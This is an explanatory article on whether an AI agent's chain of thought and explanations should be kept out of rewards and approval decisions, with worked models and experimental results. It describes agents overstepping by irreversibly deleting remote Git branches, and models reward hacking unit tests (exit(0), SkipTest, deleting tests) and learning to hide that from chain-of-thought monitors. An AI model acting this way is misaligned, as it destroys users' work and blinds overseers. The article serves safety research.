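# Should an AI agent's explanations be recorded but kept out of decisions and rewards?

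## What does it mean to record an AI agent's explanation but not act on it?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, for example by running commands, editing files, searching the web and sending messages. While it works, it also writes about what it is doing and why. Here, "explanation" means all such text, whether the agent writes it before acting, in a message to somebody, or in a report afterwards. Developers read explanations to find mistakes and misconduct. They can also use them to decide things such as the agent's score in training or whether an action may go ahead. But if a persuasive explanation gets the agent a better outcome, training can teach it to persuade instead of inform. One proposed remedy is to record explanations but not base any consequential decision about the agent on them.

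Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of cases in which its coding agent overstepped. Its engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts several of them. In one, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in Git, a widely used system for keeping versions of code. Local branches sit on one person's machine, while remote ones sit on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match against them and issued a delete command. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. Anthropic attributes the incident to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative in a way the user did not intend.

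Suppose the agent had also given a justification, such as this invented one: "These branches have had no commits for 90 days and their changes are already in the main branch, so the request covers them." That could be an accurate account of what the agent checked. It could equally be a plausible guess, or a stock phrase that tended to be rewarded in training, and a reader can't tell which from the wording alone. So it matters who or what reads the justification, and what can happen as a result. An engineer who reads it the next morning can compare it with the repository. If the program that approves commands reads it just before the deletion, the justification may be the reason the branches are deleted.

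### Three kinds of text, four kinds of decision

A reasoning model is trained by its developer to work through problems in writing, so it produces a chain of thought (CoT) before it answers or acts. In the branch case, the CoT might list branch names and dates and consider what counts as "old". Because this text comes before the command, it can help produce the command. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it sometimes must, because of how the models are built. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, in which information moves up through a fixed stack of layers. A Transformer can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down and reading it again, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. For hard tasks, the CoT therefore serves as working memory, and by default people can understand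 it.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from propensity, the tendency to think out loud when the task does not require it. Deleting old branches is easy enough that an agent could do it with hardly any written reasoning, so an innocent-looking CoT would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

Messages to users and reviewers serve a different purpose from the chain of thought (CoT), such as asking permission to delete stale branches or reporting that the agent has removed fourteen of them. Developers shape these messages to be helpful and clear, and they can hardly avoid doing so, because users need to understand what the agent has done. A rule against training the CoT would therefore need considerable adjustment before it could apply to messages.

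An after-the-fact report is text the agent writes once it has finished acting, for instance when the engineer asks why it deleted the branches. The report may be accurate, but it cannot have helped cause the deletion, and the agent writes it already knowing about the complaint.

Any of these texts could influence four decisions, which together make up the decision path. A developer may use the text to compute the reward, the number that steers training. A person or program may use it to decide whether to approve an action. It may count towards an evaluation score, which measures the agent's skill or safety. A developer may also consider it when choosing which model to release. Reward repeatedly changes the model itself. An approval changes only the current session, unless its outcome is also used in training. Evaluation and release influence which version is selected. If a team trains five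 versions and releases the one whose reasoning reads best, it favours good-looking reasoning even if that reasoning never affected the reward.

### "Keep it out" is a family of policies

People who agree that explanations should stay out of decisions may have quite different rules in mind, because the three kinds of text and four decisions can be combined in many ways. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, since the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary. Anthropic keeps explanations out of a different decision, whether to approve an agent's commands. Its approval classifier for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of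 the agent's prose.

| Policy | Who may still read the explanation | What it may still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Output-only reward: the grader receives the answer or action alone | Monitors, approvers, researchers | Approval, evaluation scores, release |
| Approval without the agent's prose | Users, monitors, researchers | Reward, evaluation scores, release |
| Raw CoT hidden from users, with no training on policy or taste | The developer | Monitoring and investigation |
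| Exclusion from all four decisions | Monitors, researchers | Research and inquiries |
| Sealed record | Nobody, until an incident | The inquiry into that incident |

The protection a sealed record offers has a serious drawback. If the agent had written in its CoT that other people might still need these branches, nobody would have read it until someone missed their work. An output-only reward is a looser arrangement that lets a developer read everything and stop the deletion because of what the agent wrote. Strictly speaking, that puts the explanation back into an approval decision. Much depends on whether the explanation can help get an action approved or can only stop it. If it can only stop an action, the agent gains nothing by writing persuasively, but if those stops also lower the reward, training will come to favour leaving such concerns out of the explanation.

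OpenAI's later position is worded more loosely than its 2024 one. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that the company aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure directly" on chains of thought, which leaves room for weak or indirect pressure.

### Rewards, graders and monitors

Optimization pressure is the tendency of training or selection to favour text that leads to better outcomes. It is strongest in reinforcement learning, where the developer has the model attempt a task many times and gives each attempt a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights so that what the model wrote and did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely, and what it wrote and did in low-scoring ones less likely. If attempts containing the words "already in the main branch" score a little higher on average, the model will come to use those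 words more often, even if it has no wish to please and whether or not anyone has merged the branches.

For some tasks an ordinary program can compute the reward, for example by running tests on the agent's code. For others the developer uses a grader. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes graders as language models that read transcripts and produce scores, which then inform the reward. The agent's chain of thought (CoT) is in the decision path if the transcript includes it, and the developer can make the reward output-only by removing it. Korbak and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning still shapes the CoT indirectly, through its contribution to a final answer that scores well, which is how a model learns to reason usefully.

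A monitor reads the agent's actions, its text or both and flags what looks like misbehaviour. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or take a closer look. A grader may use the same software and even the same prompt, but its verdict is used to lower the agent's reward rather than to hold up an action. OpenAI already uses chain-of-thought monitors to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

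### How researchers score monitorability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

To put a number on it, Guan and colleagues use a measure with the unlovely name of g-mean squared. It combines two proportions. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. The score is their product:

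g-mean² = TPR × TNR

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sessions, the agent deletes branches without authority in 100. The monitor flags 80 of those, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.8. It passes 810 of the 900 harmless sessions, so its true negative rate (TNR) is 0.9, and its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged every session would have a TPR of 1 but a TNR of 0, so its score would be 0.

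Another advantage of the product, explained in the blog post *CoT monitorability* (2026), is that it does not depend on how often the agent misbehaves. Suppose that a better-behaved agent makes unauthorised deletions in only 10 of the 1,000 sessions, and the monitor is as accurate as before. The product is still 0.72. F1, a common alternative that combines the TPR with the share of flags that are correct, would fall from about 0.59 to about 0.14, so the safer agent would look much harder to monitor.

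The score can also hide how much misbehaviour a monitor misses. A monitor with a TPR of 0.64 and a TNR of 1 gets the same score as one with 0.8 on both, yet it misses 36% of the misbehaviour rather than 20%. For an irreversible deletion, that difference could matter more than the score. The score also depends on both the agent and the monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) treats monitorability as a property of the model alone, but the score it reports holds only for the monitor used in the paper.

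Testing a monitor also requires knowing which cases were bad. In one type of test, Guan and colleagues run the same problem many times with and without an intervention, such as a hint towards a wrong answer, and check whether the behaviour becomes more frequent. If it doesn't, there is nothing for the monitor to detect. With 30 samples on each side, chance alone can produce an apparent effect. In a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, this made the monitor's score seem to drop late in a training run, when the model had mostly stopped sandbagging. The team now uses some of the samples to decide whether an effect exists and the rest to compute the score. From about training step 600 onward, too few problems show an effect to report a useful score. A falling score therefore doesn't prove obfuscation, in which the reasoning text hides a behaviour that continues.

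Monitorability is also a weaker demand than faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what produced the action. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication. Its chain of thought is incomplete, but a monitor that can do the arithmetic can still follow it. Similarly, an agent need not write that deleting a remote branch affects colleagues if the monitor can work that out, but it does need to reveal somewhere that it is about to delete remote branches on a guess.

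### Where the proposal came from

The idea of overseeing a model through its plain-language reasoning predates today's reasoning models. In August 2022, Lanham's *Externalized Reasoning Oversight* proposed making language models think out loud and using the text to oversee them. Lanham considered both blocking outputs whose reasoning looked bad and training models towards reasoning that people approved of, but warned that the training might push a model to obfuscate. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, OpenAI reported a 2025 experiment in which training against a chain-of-thought monitor produced bad behaviour that the monitor could not detect.

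The July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues turned this into something like a common position. They came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AISI and several independent groups, though they wrote as individuals. The paper called CoT monitorability a fragile opportunity. Heavier reinforcement learning could make reasoning drift away from readable English. Developers could damage monitorability directly, by training the reasoning for style, brevity or politeness, or indirectly, by training the answers that follow the reasoning. New architectures might let models reason at length without writing anything.

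Their recommendations would let the CoT affect decisions. They want monitors to read it and developers to act on alarms. They also want developers to consider monitorability scores in decisions about training and release, so that a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became opaque. This lets text influence selection, but it favours models whose text would reveal misbehaviour rather than models whose text looks innocent. They make no recommendation on whether to show the CoT to users, because public embarrassment could push companies into training it to look safe.

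This fragility has since become easier to see. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from the UK AISI's pre-release testing that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect OpenAI's models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they grow more capable.

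The blog post *The Most Forbidden Technique* takes the strictest position on exclusion, arguing that developers should train only on the final output, and never on the method or the tool used to inspect it. Its reasoning is that an explanation is good evidence only while the agent hasn't learned which explanations are rewarded, so a developer who rewards explanations can no longer rely on them as evidence.

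Opponents generally do not deny this drawback. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* accepts that training on stand-ins for good behaviour partly selects for hidden misbehaviour, but still argues for being more open to such training. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that supervising the reasoning process may turn out to be right even if it reduces monitorability. The opponents' best argument is that correcting how an agent reasons might prevent more harm than an untouched record of its reasoning would reveal.

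## Why would an explanation become less informative once decisions depend on it?

An explanation is informative when an agent writes different things in different circumstances. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent writes that some branches are "already in the main branch" in 90% of the cases where this is true and 10% of the cases where it is false. An engineer who at first thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false can be 90% sure of it after reading it. Then a grader who can't check the repository starts giving higher scores to attempts that contain the claim. After some training, the agent writes it in 99% of the true cases and 80% of the false ones. The same engineer, starting from the same even odds, can now be only about 55% sure of the claim after reading it.

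Reinforcement learning can cause this simply through the way it assigns credit.

### How one update changes what the agent writes

Developers usually train language models by reinforcement learning with a policy gradient. The policy is the model itself, treated as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The gradient is the direction to adjust the model's parameters, or internal weights, to make rewarded text more probable. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) studies a widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt at a task relative to a group of other attempts at the same task.

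Imagine eight attempts at cleaning up old branches. Five delete the right branches and get a reward of 1, and three get 0. The average is 0.625, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.625 = 0.375 and each failed one has an advantage of −0.625. For each attempt, the algorithm then moves the parameters in the direction

advantage × Σ ∇ log π(token | everything before it)

Here π is the probability that the model gave to a token when it wrote it, and ∇ marks the change in parameters that would raise that probability fastest. The sum runs over every token the agent wrote during the attempt. All of them share one advantage, because the algorithm receives only one reward per attempt and has no information about which words earned it. A successful attempt therefore raises the probability of the delete command with the same weight of 0.375 as the reasoning that found the right branches,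 a mistaken remark about Git that happened to do no harm, and the sentence that reassured the user.

Some of this averages out over many attempts. If a remark appears equally often in successes and failures, training lowers its probability as much as it raises it. Text that tends to accompany reward becomes more common, and it can accompany reward for two reasons.

### Two routes from the reward to the text

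In the direct route, the grader reads the explanation, so two attempts that delete the same branches can get different rewards because one has a better explanation. This pressure matters most when the agent has little else to improve. If all eight attempts succeed and the grader adds 0.01 for a reassuring sentence, that sentence accounts for the entire difference in their rewards. A common form of GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group, so in this group a bonus of 0.01 affects the model's update as much as a bonus of 1 would.

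Penalties can do the same damage as bonuses. Cloud (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied monitors that make systematic errors, as real ones do. When a flag from the monitor lowered the reward, models learned to hack the reward in ways the monitor missed. Removing flagged attempts from the training data did not prevent the hacking either, because the hacks the monitor missed stayed in the data. Cloud's remedy confines what the model learns from flagged attempts to extra parameters, which the developer later removes. The monitor's verdict never enters the reward, so the model does not learn to evade the monitor.

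The indirect route needs no reader. A chain of thought (CoT) comes before the action, so a reward for the action reinforces the useful reasoning that led to it. It also reinforces anything else that tends to appear in successful attempts, which Soubki and colleagues call trait hitchhiking. They show that it follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes under natural selection:

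ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

T is the average level of a trait in the model's output, s is the score of a particular output on that trait, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. The full equation has another term for changes in the score of a given output, but this term is zero for a trait that a reader can score from the text alone. Suppose 40% of attempts contain the phrase about the main branch, and an update multiplies the probability of those attempts by 1.03 and of the others by 0.98. The covariance is 0.012, so the phrase's share rises from 40% to 41.2%. If fifty updates in a row change the odds by the same factor, the share reaches about 89%.

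The reward affects T only through ω. So a trait spreads if it accompanies whatever the reward favours, even if the trait itself isn't rewarded. Soubki and colleagues tested this first on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They rewarded only answer quality, and gave some answers a trait that correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

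They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. In the main runs, each prompt included an answer suggested by another person, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers measured sycophancy as how far a wrong suggestion drew the model towards it. The changes the equation predicted closely matched those they measured directly.

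That experiment concerned deference in a tiny model, but the equation applies to any trait that a reader can score, including candour in a CoT. It shows how a reward based only on outputs can still change the agent's reasoning. Suppose the reward counts the number of old branches deleted. When the agent reasons that colleagues may still need a branch, it is more likely to leave that branch alone and score lower. Training then makes such doubts rarer, even though no grader has read them. If the reward instead penalised deletions that colleagues later complained about, the same doubts would become more common. Researchers describe the first reward as in conflict with candid reasoning and the second as aligned with it. They call a reward orthogonal if it is unrelated to candid reasoning.

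A chain of thought (CoT) can be just as informative when it expresses doubts less often. An agent that no longer takes its colleagues into account has no such doubts to report, and a monitor can correctly conclude that it has none. The CoT becomes misleading if the agent still works out that the deletion is risky but stops writing it down.

### Why a report written afterwards is a simpler case

An agent's reward might depend only on which branches it deleted, and not on the report it writes afterward, which no grader reads. When the attempt is rewarded, a simple implementation will still make the report's tokens more likely, along with the rest of the attempt. On average, these changes to the report's tokens cancel out.

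Suppose that after a successful deletion the agent writes a plain report 70% of the time and one that admits a doubt 30% of the time. In the simplest kind of model, each option has one adjustable score, and the scores determine the probabilities. When the agent writes the plain report, the update raises that report's score by 0.3 units times the advantage. When it admits a doubt, the update lowers the plain report's score by 0.7 units times the same advantage. The expected change in the plain report's score is proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7, which is zero. The changes cancel because the advantage is the same whichever report the agent writes. This argument doesn't apply to a CoT, because different reasoning can lead to a different action and so to a different reward.

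Training can still change the mix of reports. An agent that succeeds more often will report success more often, as it should. The same parameters produce all of the agent's text, so a habit learned in its CoT or messages may carry over into its reports. But the update puts direct pressure on a report only when a grader scores it. If nobody scores after-the-fact reports or uses them to choose between models, the pressure on them almost disappears. Rewarding only the output can't remove the pressure on the CoT to the same extent.

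### What economists say about signals that people can manipulate

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them to control things. Frankel and Kartik (2019) quote his remark in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. The law gives a reason to expect explanations to become less informative when they are rewarded, but it doesn't predict by how much, and explanations that have lost half their value may still be worth using.

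The standard result in economics favours using the explanation. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) considered a principal, such as an employer, who cannot see how hard an agent works and sees only a result that depends partly on luck. In one example, the agent repairs machines, and the effort put into a repair determines the expected time until the next breakdown. If pay depends only on the result, the repairer bears the risk of bad luck. Holmström proved that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off if the contract uses it. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists regard this "informativeness principle" as the most robust result in the literature on hidden effort.

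The principle seems to count against excluding AI agents' explanations. If the CoT gives a grader information about the quality of the work that the result does not, a reward that ignores the CoT wastes that information. But in Holmström's model the evidence depends only on effort and chance, so the repairer can improve it only by working harder, whereas an AI agent can improve its explanation without improving its work.

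Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his research later moved from models focused narrowly on pay for performance to models of employees with several tasks, in firms that also use non-financial instruments. An agent that does a job and writes the account of it has two tasks, and rewarding the account may lead the agent to put its effort into the account.

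Frankel and Kartik's model of manipulation includes the example of a search engine that ranks websites using text and metadata that the websites' administrators control. Each site has a "natural action", which is how it would look if nothing depended on it, and each administrator has a "gaming ability", which determines how strongly they respond to incentives. The ranking is meant to reflect the natural action, but the data also contain manipulation, which grows in proportion to the weight that the ranking puts on them. The search engine loses information because administrators differ in how much they game the ranking. If they all gamed it equally, the search engine could subtract the same amount from each site. With AI agents, the differences would arise because explanations are embellished more in some tasks, sessions or model versions than in others.

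The paper's main result is that the search engine should commit in advance to giving the data less weight than will later seem justified.

### A worked example

A simplified version of their model gives a sense of the sizes involved. It assumes that an agent's tendency to embellish has nothing to do with the quality of its work. True quality varies from case to case with variance 1, and the decision puts weight w on the explanation. Differences in embellishment add noise with variance k·w², where k measures how easily the text can be manipulated. The average squared gap between the decision and the true quality is then

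decision error = (1 − w)² + k·w⁴

The (1 − w)² term is the loss from responding too little to real differences in quality. The k·w⁴ term is the noise from embellishment, which has variance k·w² before it enters the decision with weight w, and that weight multiplies the variance by another w².

The explanation may also have a later use. An investigator who studies the record after an incident, knows w and makes the best linear estimate of the true quality is left with

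remaining uncertainty = k·w² / (1 + k·w²)

This is a share of the uncertainty the investigator would have had without an explanation. The results for k = 1 are as follows.

| How the decision treats the explanation | Weight w | Decision error | Investigator's remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts it fully | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Keeps adjusting to the latest data | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
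| Commits to the weight with the lowest decision error | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Commits, counting the investigator's uncertainty tenfold | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Ignores it | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

A developer who studied explanations that nothing yet depended on would choose to trust them fully. Once the agent responds to the new incentive by embellishing, the developer's decisions are no better than if the developer had ignored the text. If the developer notices this and estimates the relationship again, the best weight for the current text is 0.5. The agent embellishes less at that weight, so the next estimate is 0.8. Later estimates swing by smaller amounts and settle at 0.68, which is the best weight for the text the agent writes in response to it.

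A developer who can make a binding commitment does better with a weight of 0.59 than with 0.68. A weight of 0.68 is the best one for the text as it stands, so lowering it slightly adds almost no error if the text stays the same. But the lower weight also makes the text more accurate, so overall accuracy improves.

The record is most informative when w is 0, and a small weight harms it only in proportion to w², while decision error falls by about 2w. In this model, therefore, accuracy alone never justifies ignoring the explanation completely, however large k is. The best weight stays above zero even when the investigator's uncertainty also counts. It is about 0.09 if that uncertainty counts ten times as much as decision error, and about 0.01 if it counts a hundred times as much.

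The case for a low weight also depends on the type of text. Frankel and Kartik at first assume that the decision maker does not value gaming ability for its own sake, and find that their result can reverse if the decision maker values it enough. In messages to users, part of what counts as gaming ability in their model is skill at explaining things well, which developers want, so their argument is weaker for messages than for the CoT.

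### What would justify a weight of exactly zero?

The case for excluding explanations altogether needs a further premise, such as that developers can't keep to a small weight. After committing to 0.59, a developer who examines the resulting text will find that it deserves a weight of 0.74, and so has a good reason to break the commitment. Competition adds to the temptation. Frankel and Kartik observe that a bank that makes too little use of credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to its competitors, and an AI developer that ignores useful explanations could be in the same position. Outsiders would also struggle to check a promise to use the text only a little, because a grader that is itself a language model has no explicit setting for how much the text counts. They could more easily check whether the grader receives the text at all.

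If a low weight won't last, the realistic choice may be between weights of 0.68 and 0. On decision error alone, 0.68 is much better, with an error of 0.32 compared with 1 at zero. But if the investigator's uncertainty also counts, the total loss at 0.68 is 0.32 plus 0.32 times the importance of that uncertainty. Zero becomes the better choice once that uncertainty counts a little more than twice as much as decision error. The premise that a low weight won't last can therefore justify a strict rule, but only for a developer who values the record considerably more than the immediate decisions.

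Another possible premise is that small weights have large effects. In Frankel and Kartik's model, each further step of exaggeration harms the agent more than the last, which keeps its response in proportion to the weight. A language model suffers no such harm from adding a reassuring sentence. Some developers penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, which has a similar effect. Once training has settled, halving the bonus for a sentence halves the shift in its log-odds. Without that penalty, a small bonus may produce the same change as a large one, only more slowly, and GRPO can remove even that delay because it divides by the spread of rewards.

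If any positive weight in the worked example, however small, eventually produces noise with variance 1, the best positive weight is 0.5. This gives a decision error of 0.5 and an investigator's uncertainty of 0.5. Excluding the text gives a decision error of 1 and no uncertainty, so a weight of zero is now best if the investigator's uncertainty counts for more than decision error. This is the strongest argument for complete exclusion, though it depends on how the developer trains the model.

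People also worry that concealment spreads, so that an agent that learns to write for a grader in one setting does so in others. Training one tendency can affect another. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, November 2026) describes a project that trained models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies and measured the effect on all the others. Outsiders and the project's own team tried to predict the pattern. The best set of predictions had a rank correlation with the results of 0.30 or 0.36, depending on how the scoring treated blank entries, and the highest possible score was 0.85. So developers can't yet reliably predict where a trained habit will turn up. The project used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, so its results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

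By itself, however, spreading justifies a smaller weight rather than a zero weight. If a weight of 0.01 teaches only a slight habit, then only a slight habit can spread. Wider spreading increases the harm from each unit of embellishment, which is like making the investigator's uncertainty count for more. It would justify a zero weight if many weak incentives could add up to one strong habit. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to suggest how that might happen. In the model, reasoning explicitly about how to get reward can come to dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start, provided that the training tasks are diverse enough. Working out what graders like helps on every task, unlike a trick that works for only one grader. This is a hypothesis about reward-seeking in general, and the toy model does not cover small rewards for explanations.

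All of these premises depend on how much a given weight changes the text, which the worked example assumes through k. Researchers have recently started to measure pressures of this kind. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), published by the safety organisation Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. This framework measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The covariance that Soubki and colleagues use measures how much an update changes a trait. Breaking this change down by source could help a developer find out, for example, how much of a decline in voiced doubts came from a grader reading the text and how much from rewards for the action.

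A developer could use such a tool to test the claim that small weights have large effects, by training the same model with text weights of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 and comparing the pressure on candid statements in each run. But a scorer can only count a trait it can recognise. Reasoning that successfully hides a behaviour looks the same to a scorer as reasoning from an agent with nothing to hide, so a rise in concealment could be mistaken for better behaviour. An experimenter can get round this by choosing a misbehaviour that shows up in the agent's actions, such as tampering with a test, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

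## What happened when experimenters rewarded or penalised a model's reasoning?

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published the first experiment to show a model learning to write a chain of thought (CoT) that hid its reward hacking (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). OpenAI was then training its most capable reasoning model partly on coding tasks. In each task, the agent had to change a code repository until it passed a set of unit tests, which are short programs that each check whether one piece of code behaves as it should.

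During that training run, the agent found two ways to pass the tests without writing the code. It could call exit(0), which ended the program before all the tests had run, or it could raise an exception named SkipTest, which made the testing software skip the check. Both tricks soon spread to nearly every task. They left recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could later identify the attempts in which the agent had cheated by searching for those strings.

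This let them compare two monitors. Both were the same older model, GPT-4o, but only one of them could read the agent's CoT.

| What the monitor read | exit(0) cases caught | SkipTest cases caught | Overall | Flags that matched a known trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, final outputs and CoT | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The last column understates both monitors' performance, because a flag for any other kind of cheating counts against them. The CoT helped so much because the agent often stated its plan outright, in one case with the words "Let's hack", so even a monitor much weaker at programming than the agent could catch it. The detection rates cover only two tricks that the researchers already knew about, although the researchers had found few others that the monitor missed.

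### From detecting cheating to penalising it

If a model's chain of thought reveals an intention to cheat, a developer might hope to remove the cheating by penalising the intention. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less capable model. They told it not to edit the tests but left it able to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed every test as the model had left them but failed at least one of the original tests.

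One agent earned its reward by passing the tests. It cheated more and more as training went on, and openly said so. By halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the agent's chain of thought caught almost all of the cheating. A second agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests without triggering this monitor. It wrote more genuine solutions than the first agent and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

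OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) includes a sample from each agent. The unpenalised agent reasoned that it could add a function to skip every test, and then added one. The penalised agent wrote at length about why a counter might be going up when it shouldn't, ended by mentioning that one option was to adapt the test to the behaviour, and then deleted the line that tested the counter. Someone who already knew about the deletion might recognise that last remark as a clue, but it would be easy to miss among so much ordinary debugging.

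The same monitor had a different effect when it only filtered finished work. An agent kept producing solutions to a task until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32. Early in training, the penalised agent did better, with more genuine solutions and no more cheating than the unpenalised agent. About a quarter of the way through, however, cheating among its accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the unpenalised agent's stayed low. By the middle of training, the unpenalised agent often used up all 32 attempts without producing anything the monitor would accept. That is inconvenient, but the developer can also see from this that the agent has learned to cheat. The agent learned to hide its plans when the CoT was used to set its reward, but not when the CoT was used only to block an action.

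### The monitorability tax

A developer who could tell when concealment began could stop training then and keep the early benefits. Baker and colleagues could detect it because they had designed tasks in which cheating was easy to label. In most real training, a developer would see only improving scores and few alarms from the monitor.

OpenAI's researchers therefore suggest that developers may have to leave the chain of thought free of strong pressure and accept a model that is slightly less capable or costs more to run, which they call a "monitorability tax". OpenAI describes the capability gain from the penalty as small and doubts that it is worth losing an effective monitor. It does not rule out light supervision of the chain of thought, but recommends extreme caution.

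OpenAI later used the term for a related trade-off. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The tax is then mainly the extra computation, which a developer can measure fairly directly. It is harder to measure what a developer gives up by not penalising bad reasoning, because the apparent gains from the penalty may include undetected cheating.

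### What a low monitor score can hide

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) tested how much a developer can learn from the score of a monitor used in training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on short Python problems. For each problem, the model could see one test but not two others. The easiest way to cheat was to write a program that returned the visible test's expected answer.

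A model that plans to do this can settle on its answer almost immediately, so Zhou and Tao penalised early commitment. Their software cut the model's reasoning short, made the model answer from what it had written so far, and checked whether this matched its final answer. One version of the penalty checked at five points in the reasoning, and the other checked only once, a quarter of the way through. Scores ran from 0 to 1, higher for earlier commitment. They trained the model three times with each version, changing only the random seed, which controls the randomness in training.

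| Penalty | Seed | Median monitor score | Attempts that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one | Attempts that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 98.4% | 0.0% |
| Five checks | 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five checks | 1 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five checks | 2 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One check | 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| One check | 1 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| One check | 2 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

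All six penalised runs ended with a median score of zero, but Zhou and Tao counted between 9% and 94% of attempts as hacking. The mean score was no better a guide to hacking, since among the runs with a single check, the one that hacked most had the lowest mean. The three runs with the least hacking, at 9% to 16%, were not necessarily honest, and hacking might have taken over with more training. But a program with an ordinary bug can also pass the visible test and fail a hidden one, so some of those attempts may not have been cheating.

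The models in the worse runs had learned to delay their answers. In one run, all 128 sampled attempts began with a promise to read the test carefully, and 119 of the 120 hacking programs just returned the expected answer. The padding delayed the model's answer until after the early checks, which made it easy to avoid a penalty that applied only to attempts that committed to an answer earlier than the average for the same problem. A better-designed penalty might be harder to avoid, but a low score would still need confirmation from another source.

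Another of their monitors was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Before training, it was the best of the three monitors at telling hacking attempts from others. It failed during training because the software applied it at a different point in the text, where its score was practically zero from the first recorded step. A score near zero suggests no hacking, yet all three runs with this monitor ended with hacking in at least 95% of attempts.

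Only the hidden tests distinguished the better runs from the worse ones. Anyone who trains a model against a monitor therefore needs to check the model's behaviour separately, without using the results in the reward.

### When does a reward for the text lead to concealment?

Some rewards for reasoning are harmless. Researchers use the distinction between conflicting, aligned and orthogonal rewards to predict which ones cause trouble, based on what each part of the reward acts on. A reward for the output shapes the model's computation, because the model has to do whatever work produces a high-scoring answer, while a reward for the chain of thought (CoT) shapes only the words. The CoT stays informative if the same words can both earn the CoT reward and describe the computation.

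Suppose a grader gives an agent extra reward for reasoning in capital letters. If the agent intends to cheat on its tests, it can say so in capitals and collect both this reward and the reward for passing. The two rewards are orthogonal, meaning that earning one doesn't make the other harder to earn, and a monitor can still read the plan.

Suppose instead that the grader penalises any reasoning about cheating, and that cheating is the easiest way to pass the tests. If the agent plans to cheat and says so, it loses reward. It can stop cheating or stop describing it, and the second makes the output reward easier to earn, so the two rewards are in conflict. They are aligned when the agent has to do better work to earn the CoT reward, as when a grader rewards each sound step in a calculation and the steps lead to the right answer.

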